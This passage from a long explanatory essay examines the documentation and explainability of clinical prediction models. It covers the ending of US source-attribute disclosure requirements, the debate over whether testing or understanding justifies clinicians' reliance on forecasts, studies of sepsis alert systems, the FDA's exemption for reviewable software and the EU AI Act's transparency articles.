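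ONC's first reason, its judgment that clinicians lacked time to read the documents, also doesn't match the effects it looked for, which were the removal of bad algorithms and the testing of models on local data. Hospital committees and technical staff usually do this work, so whether a nurse reads a document doesn't show whether an analyst has used it to plan a test.

The complaint about uneven rules is stronger. A hospital might receive 31 source attributes for the sepsis model in its record software and nothing comparable for one it bought from another company. Abolishing the requirement treats both models equally by removing the information about the first. Extending the requirement would be better if the documents are useful, but ONC could not do that alone. If they are useless, extending it would only add to the cost.

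### The case for other readers

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments on the source attributes opposed their removal, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy, govern and check the safety of AI tools. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made a detailed case in a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026). His office began asking hospitals in August 2022 how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models, and reported that vendors often treated important information as proprietary.

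This is good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but it doesn't show that source attributes supplied it, since the inquiry began more than two years before developers had to provide them. Bonta also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. But the respondents were members of an organisation that promotes model cards, some of them worked in the technology industry or at universities, and people can consider a document important without reading it. Bonta credits CHAI with deploying its cards in 36 health systems. CHAI's website describes 36 organisations as supporters of a public registry of cards, which is a smaller commitment if these are the same 36.

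Bonta's argument about discrimination law relies less on opinion. Federal rules require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use variables such as race, sex or age. Vendors had to disclose in the source attributes whether a predictive tool used race, sex or date of birth. A compliance officer needs this information once for each tool, and it is useful even if no nurse reads it and no patient recovers sooner. Without the disclosure requirement, the officer has to ask each vendor, who may not answer.

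He also argues that if clinicians find the documents hard to use, ONC should improve them. He accepts that some may be inadequate or even misleading, and mentions a 2024 settlement in Texas over a health care AI developer's false claims about its products. Someone would still need to check the improved documents, and HTI-1 did not require anyone to test a developer's figures independently. He adds that although the requirement did not bind every company, it reached most American acute-care hospitals outside the federal system because nearly all of them use certified software.

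These points reflect a disagreement about who has to prove what. ONC wanted evidence that the requirement worked before it would keep imposing the cost. Its opponents think a company that sells a tool for use on patients should have to describe it unless there is a good reason not to. Evidence that people use the documentation could settle ONC's question, but not whether hospitals are entitled to the information anyway.

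### What logs and purchasing records would show

Several kinds of record could show whether anyone used the source attributes and what they did as a result.

| Record | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Who opened a document, when, and for which tool | Copies passed around by email; whether readers understood them |
| Hospitals' own entries in the source attributes | Whether staff added local test results | Results that staff kept elsewhere |
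| Committee minutes and contracts | Whether a document led to a rejected tool, a new threshold or a local test | Decisions nobody wrote down |
| Alert and treatment records | Whether staff responded differently afterwards | The reason, if other things changed at the same time |

A low number of views would not necessarily mean that the documentation had little effect. A single analyst could read that the developer never tested the model on surgical patients and persuade the hospital to switch off the alerts on its surgical wards, which would affect every patient there. Even a thousand views would mean little if they came from clinicians who clicked the link by mistake and closed the document after two seconds. Researchers would need to connect views with later decisions and ask the committee whether it would have made the same decision without the document.

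After the requirement ends on 28 December 2026, some developers may stop supplying the documents while others continue. Researchers could estimate the effect on local testing by comparing hospitals that lose the documents with hospitals that keep them, before and after the change. Suppose the share of hospitals that test most of their models falls from 70% to 66% where the documents disappear and rises from 72% to 74% where they remain. The estimated effect of losing the documents would be (66 − 70) − (74 − 72) = −6 percentage points, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. ONC's survey of hospitals already asks about local testing, so a question about documentation would be a small addition. Developers would also have to keep any access logs they have from 2025 and 2026, because nobody can reconstruct them later.

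Records of what staff do with a model's output can show how often they overrule it, which a description of the model would not. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised that to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. The public has details of the pilot's problems only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain government records.

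The blog advises hospitals to write the 31 source attributes into their purchase contracts, ask for them again with every update, and record which alerts staff override. Large health systems may have the lawyers and bargaining power to do this. Independent hospitals will find it harder, and they already test their models much less often than hospitals in larger systems.

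## Must a clinician understand a forecast in order to rely on it?

A clinician who never opens a model's documentation may still have good reason to rely on its forecasts if someone competent has tested the model on similar patients. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers disagree about whether testing is enough or the clinician must also understand why the model produced a particular forecast. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the subject and found no consensus and no trend over time.

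The disagreement matters most for patients unlike those in the test. Suppose the fictional Ward Deterioration Score from an earlier section gives a forecast of 20%, above its alert threshold of 12%, for a man who had a heart transplant last year. Transplant surgery cuts the nerves to the heart, which usually beats faster at rest afterwards, so his heart rate of 105 may be normal for him. He also takes anti-rejection drugs, which weaken his immune system and can hide early signs of infection, but the model doesn't have them as an input. His forecast may be too high because of the heart rate or too low because of the drugs.

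The model's average accuracy doesn't show how accurate it is for a particular kind of patient. In its local test, the score was correct for 895 of 1,000 patients. If ten of the 1,000 had transplanted hearts, the overall accuracy could be 89.5% whether the model was right about all ten or wrong about all ten. Even if the hospital checked and found that the model was right about all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such patients would run from 69% to 100%.

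### The case for relying on tests

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque models with drugs that doctors use without fully knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. London argues that doctors often know a treatment works before they know why, and that their theories about why have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false.

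London would limit each model to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He applies this to the model mentioned earlier that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. It correctly predicted how these patients fare under their usual care, which is aggressive. It would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide who needs that care, which is a different task and would need its own test.

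The comparison with drugs is less convincing for the transplant patient. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who point out that researchers often expect a drug's effect to carry over to new settings, whereas a model's accuracy can fall sharply even at another hospital in the same city. One model for diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many photographs ungradable. Another critic argues that a doctor can decide against prescribing lithium for a patient whose age or ethnicity was rare in the trials.

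Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare a patient with an opaque model's training data in the same way. They are right that this check requires no explanation of the forecast. But it requires a card that describes the training patients in enough detail, and the fictional score's card doesn't mention transplants. If it did, the doctor would learn that the forecast was based on little evidence, but not whether 20% was too high or too low.

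In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) base the argument from testing on a philosophical position they call computational reliabilism. In their view, a doctor is justified in believing a model's result if the process behind it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this can come from checking the model against known answers and real data, testing whether its results are artefacts of its simplifications, reviewing its past successes and failures, and seeking expert judgement. They doubt that explanations can replace this evidence, because if a second algorithm explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second and may be no better able to inspect it.

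Reliabilism faces what philosophers call the generality problem. The transplant patient's forecast comes from applying the score to ward patients, which is reliable, but it also comes from applying the score to people with transplanted hearts, and nobody knows how reliable that is. The theory alone doesn't determine which description the doctor should use. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge a similar problem between hospitals. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

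Durán and Jongsma also hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. If a reliable model predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both doctors put safety first, and a better explanation of the forecast would not settle which risk they should accept.

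Other writers argue that explanations can do harm by giving false reassurance. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to give doctors the promised trust, transparency and protection against bias in decisions about individual patients. One reason is that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a single patient and fall back on intuition, as *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises the argument.

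*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "ersatz understanding" for people's belief that they understand a model when they have seen only a simpler imitation of it. The paper compares medical AI with approved drugs. Many doctors trust these drugs without knowing the trials behind them, because they know regulators and other experts have examined the evidence. The paper therefore recommends that regulators put more weight on well-designed clinical trials and less on explanations for higher-risk AI tools.

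This objection does not apply to every kind of sensitivity analysis. LIME approximates the model with a simpler one, but a what-if display runs the real model on changed inputs. Babic and colleagues recommend letting users request such runs. Suppose the transplant patient's doctor enters a heart rate of 80 instead of 105, and the forecast falls from 20% to 9%. The doctor now knows the alert depends on a heart rate that may be normal for this patient. But the 9% cannot safely replace the original forecast, because the model still does not account for the immune-suppressing drugs and nobody has tested it with adjusted heart rates.

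A model could also warn users when a patient is unlike those in its training data. Kelly wants evidence that a model makes less certain predictions for such patients and refers their cases to a person. This would help with a patient whose lactate is far outside the usual range. But a warning based only on heart rate, lactate, blood pressure and age can't detect a transplant. The transplant patient's heart rate of 105 is common on a ward, and his other three values could be ordinary too.

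### The case for understanding

Cinà and colleagues argue that a hospital can demand both testing and explanation. They also think the comparison with drugs is misleading. Hospitals allow only specialists to operate X-ray machines, because users need to know enough about such complex equipment to control its failures. Trials are slow and expensive, so an explanation that exposed an implausible model beforehand could save a hospital from running a pointless trial. The history of radical mastectomy is a reason for caution about judging models by their plausibility, because a model that fits current medical theory can still be wrong.

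Their best argument for explaining individual forecasts is that an input such as glucose has a clear meaning, unlike a highlighted patch on a scan. If a SHAP chart shows that the model treated a blood result as harmless when the doctor finds it worrying, the doctor has a specific reason to doubt the forecast. In the transplant patient's case, the chart could show that heart rate raised the predicted risk, and the doctor could recognise the mistake.

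However, the chart would have no bar for the immune-suppressing drugs. The experiments with wrong forecasts give little assurance that clinicians would notice that omission, or the misleading heart rate, during a busy shift.

Clinicians also have to justify their decisions to patients. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors need to explain what a result implies and what the treatment options are, but not the algorithm. Blackman and Veerapen compare an unexplained forecast with a diagnosis of an idiopathic disease, one whose cause is unknown. If the transplant patient asks why he is moving to intensive care, the best answer will usually come from his examination and blood results. If he looks well and the forecast is the only reason, the doctor could say that about 20 in 100 patients with similar scores get worse, but that very few of them had transplanted hearts. A card could include both facts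 if the hospital had recorded them, whereas a SHAP chart doesn't show either.

The demand for understanding is stronger when a model is used to decide who receives something scarce. Babic and colleagues give the example of predicting kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use a model simple enough to read, even if it were less accurate, and publish its rules in advance, because a patient refused dialysis is entitled to know that the procedure was fair. A chart produced after the refusal would not assure the patient of this.

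To contest an error, someone has to find out what went wrong. Babic and colleagues warn that an explanation can hinder this, since it only approximates the model that made the mistake. If the hospital has stored the inputs, staff can rerun the model and may find that it received a lactate result in the wrong unit, or that correcting the heart rate would have cleared the alert. To show that the score is wrong for transplant patients in general, they would still need outcomes from many such patients.

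Cinà and colleagues suggest a way to connect the two kinds of evidence. A nurse who sees a strange reason in the explanation of one forecast could report it, and the hospital could then check its data for the same fault in other patients' forecasts.

Some arguments for explanation hold only if clinicians have nothing but the model to go on. Blackman and Veerapen object that many writers confuse using an opaque model with automating decisions or basing them on the model alone. They find the case against opaque systems that act by themselves compelling, but not the case against all opaque tools. On a ward where an alert only prompts a bedside examination, a nurse can respond sensibly without understanding the score. The examination no longer protects patients if staff skip it because the score is low.

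### How staff came to rely on two sepsis systems

Duke University Hospital began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. The system uses deep learning, whose workings are especially hard to interpret. Rapid response nurses monitored a list of patients and their risk levels, reviewed the charts of those at high risk and phoned the emergency physicians. The physicians still decided whether to treat, but they did so after hearing from a colleague who had reviewed the chart.

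In a 2020 account of the project, Mark Sendak and colleagues attributed trust mainly to the way the team introduced the tool. The developers worked with clinicians to define the problem, built relationships with the staff it affected, respected professional discretion and kept collecting feedback. The Model Facts label gave staff written information about the tool, but the nurses also had regular contact with people who could answer questions and change how it worked, which a vendor's document can't provide.

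In 2022 Katharine Henry and colleagues published interviews with 20 clinicians who used TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins. The clinicians did not need a deep understanding of machine learning to trust the system. Their trust grew through experience with it, endorsement by experts and evidence that it had been validated. They also valued a design that left decisions to them and supported the rest of their work, and they saw the system as a partner rather than a replacement for their judgement.

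A second 2022 study by Henry's team examined how clinicians responded to TREWS alerts at five hospitals over two years. Physicians and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond and to confirm alerts for patients who did have sepsis. Among flagged patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than the others, after adjustment for severity of illness.

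These figures show that staff used the system and did not approve every alert. The study did not compare staff who understood the model with staff who didn't, so we can't conclude from it that understanding was unnecessary for good decisions. The difference in treatment times may also be partly due to differences between patients, since clinicians probably confirm an alert faster when sepsis is obvious. Higher confirmation among patients with sepsis is encouraging, but a clinician who confirmed every alert would also have a high confirmation rate for those patients.

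Clinicians learn little from experience about how accurate a forecast is for rare patients. If one alert in 200 concerns someone with a transplanted heart, a nurse who handles 400 alerts will see about two such patients. Confidence gained from the other 398 alerts could make the nurse less likely to question the forecast for these two.

### What interviews reveal about trust

In the interviews at the Danish online clinic described earlier, psychologists began to trust the model within an hour. Kelly and colleagues spoke to five of the nine psychologists on the clinic's screening team while each tried the model on invented patients. The display showed the probability of each of four treatments, how uncertain that probability was, and which questionnaire answers counted for and against it. One invented patient feared bridges and heights but had low scores on the questionnaires the psychologists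 usually relied on. Several psychologists noticed the reported phobia only when the model or its explanation pointed to it. They could then check it in the patient's record without understanding the model.

The psychologists also trusted the model more when its recommendation matched their own, but a match was weaker evidence that the recommendation was right than it seemed. The developers had trained the model on the treatments that the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for past patients, so it had learned to reproduce their choices. Suppose that a psychologist and a model each choose between two treatments for 100 patients, and each is wrong for 20 of them. The table shows how strong the evidence from their agreement would be.

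| | Patients on whom they agree | Agreed choices that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors (both wrong for 4 patients) | 68 | 6% |
| Shared errors (both wrong for 15 patients) | 90 | 17% |

If a clinician and a model made the same errors, they would agree more often, but their agreement would be less reliable. One psychologist recognised this problem, saying "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". The researchers had not shown the psychologists any data on the model's accuracy. Another psychologist objected to letting the model turn anyone away.

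Clinicians in one study wanted explanations mainly to settle disagreements with the forecast. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 staff who provided HIV care in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. The staff tried a display meant to show the risk that treatment would stop controlling the virus. One participant would open an explanation if the forecast conflicted with their own view, but probably not if the two matched. In the example with shared errors, such a clinician would examine the 10 disagreements and miss the 15 patients about whom the clinician and the forecast were both wrong.

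Some participants also read the explanations as lists of problems to solve. One imagined a 67% risk that included 20 points for drug use and 15 for homelessness, and said that social workers could look for housing. The 15 points would describe the model's forecast, not how much housing would reduce the patient's risk, though helping the patient find housing may still be excellent care. Another participant said, "I don't need a risk assessment," and wanted help choosing an intervention, which a forecast alone can't give.

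Wu and colleagues used a static mock-up with three invented patients. The risk levels on the screen were illustrations, not their model's forecasts. Participants rated their trust at 3.96 out of 5, but they had seen no real forecasts that could be right or wrong. Interviews like these are a good way to find out what staff look for, what they misread and when they would refuse to use a tool. To find out whether their trust is deserved, researchers would have to compare staff's actions with patients' outcomes, including those of unusual patients.

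### The American exemption for reviewable software

American law partly treats clinicians' ability to understand software as an alternative to regulating it. Under a 2016 statute, software that supports health professionals' decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the developer intends professionals to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or certain signals.

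The FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe the software's logic, underlying data and test results in plain language. The software should also show which of the patient's data it used and identify missing or unusual values. A model card could give the general description, but the live display has to give the details for each patient. A what-if display could help a professional check a recommendation, though the guidance doesn't require one.

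Sepsis and deterioration alerts are unlikely to qualify for the exemption, however good their documentation is. The FDA considers software for time-critical decisions ineligible because a professional may not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The 2022 version of the guidance listed an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as an example of a device. Hospitals can still use software that isn't exempt, but its developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective.

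Those who favour testing can object that the exemption depends on what a professional is able to review. Nobody has to show that professionals do review it, or that they notice errors when they do. A slow, well-documented calculator with mediocre accuracy could therefore qualify when an accurate sepsis alert could not. A reviewable basis would help the transplant patient only if his doctor checked the inputs and recognised what was missing.

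### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires both testing and understanding for systems it classifies as high-risk. Three of its articles are relevant to what people need to know about a forecast.

| Article | Who needs to understand | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The hospital or professional using the system | Enough transparency and instructions to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
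| 14 | The people overseeing the system | The ability to understand its limits, watch for over-reliance, interpret its output and override it |
| 86 | A person affected by certain decisions | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

A 2026 amendment postponed Articles 13 and 14. According to Günther and colleagues, the articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products covered by other EU safety laws. A deterioration score that counts as a medical device would normally belong to the second group. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients.

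Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so many patients whose doctors use a medical device would have no right to an explanation under it. It also applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but Article 86 may have little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027.

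A good model card could meet much of Article 13, since it can describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and inputs. Günther and colleagues argue that their explanation cards could also help, because these state which conclusions a SHAP chart supports for a particular patient. That is their legal analysis, not a regulator's decision. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards, and developers who follow them once they are finished will be presumed to comply with the Act.

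Documentation alone cannot satisfy Article 14. A what-if display could help a doctor interpret the transplant patient's forecast, and a card could state that nobody has tested the score on people like him. The hospital would still have to give the doctor enough training, time and authority to overrule the forecast.

An explanation for a patient under Article 86 has to cover the decision as well as the forecast. A SHAP chart would omit the hospital's alert threshold, the doctor's examination and the reason for choosing one treatment over another. Suppose a triage system had given the transplant patient a low priority in the emergency department. He would need to know how far the staff had relied on that result and whether anyone had considered his transplant. The vendor could explain how the system used his heart rate, but only the hospital could answer those questions.
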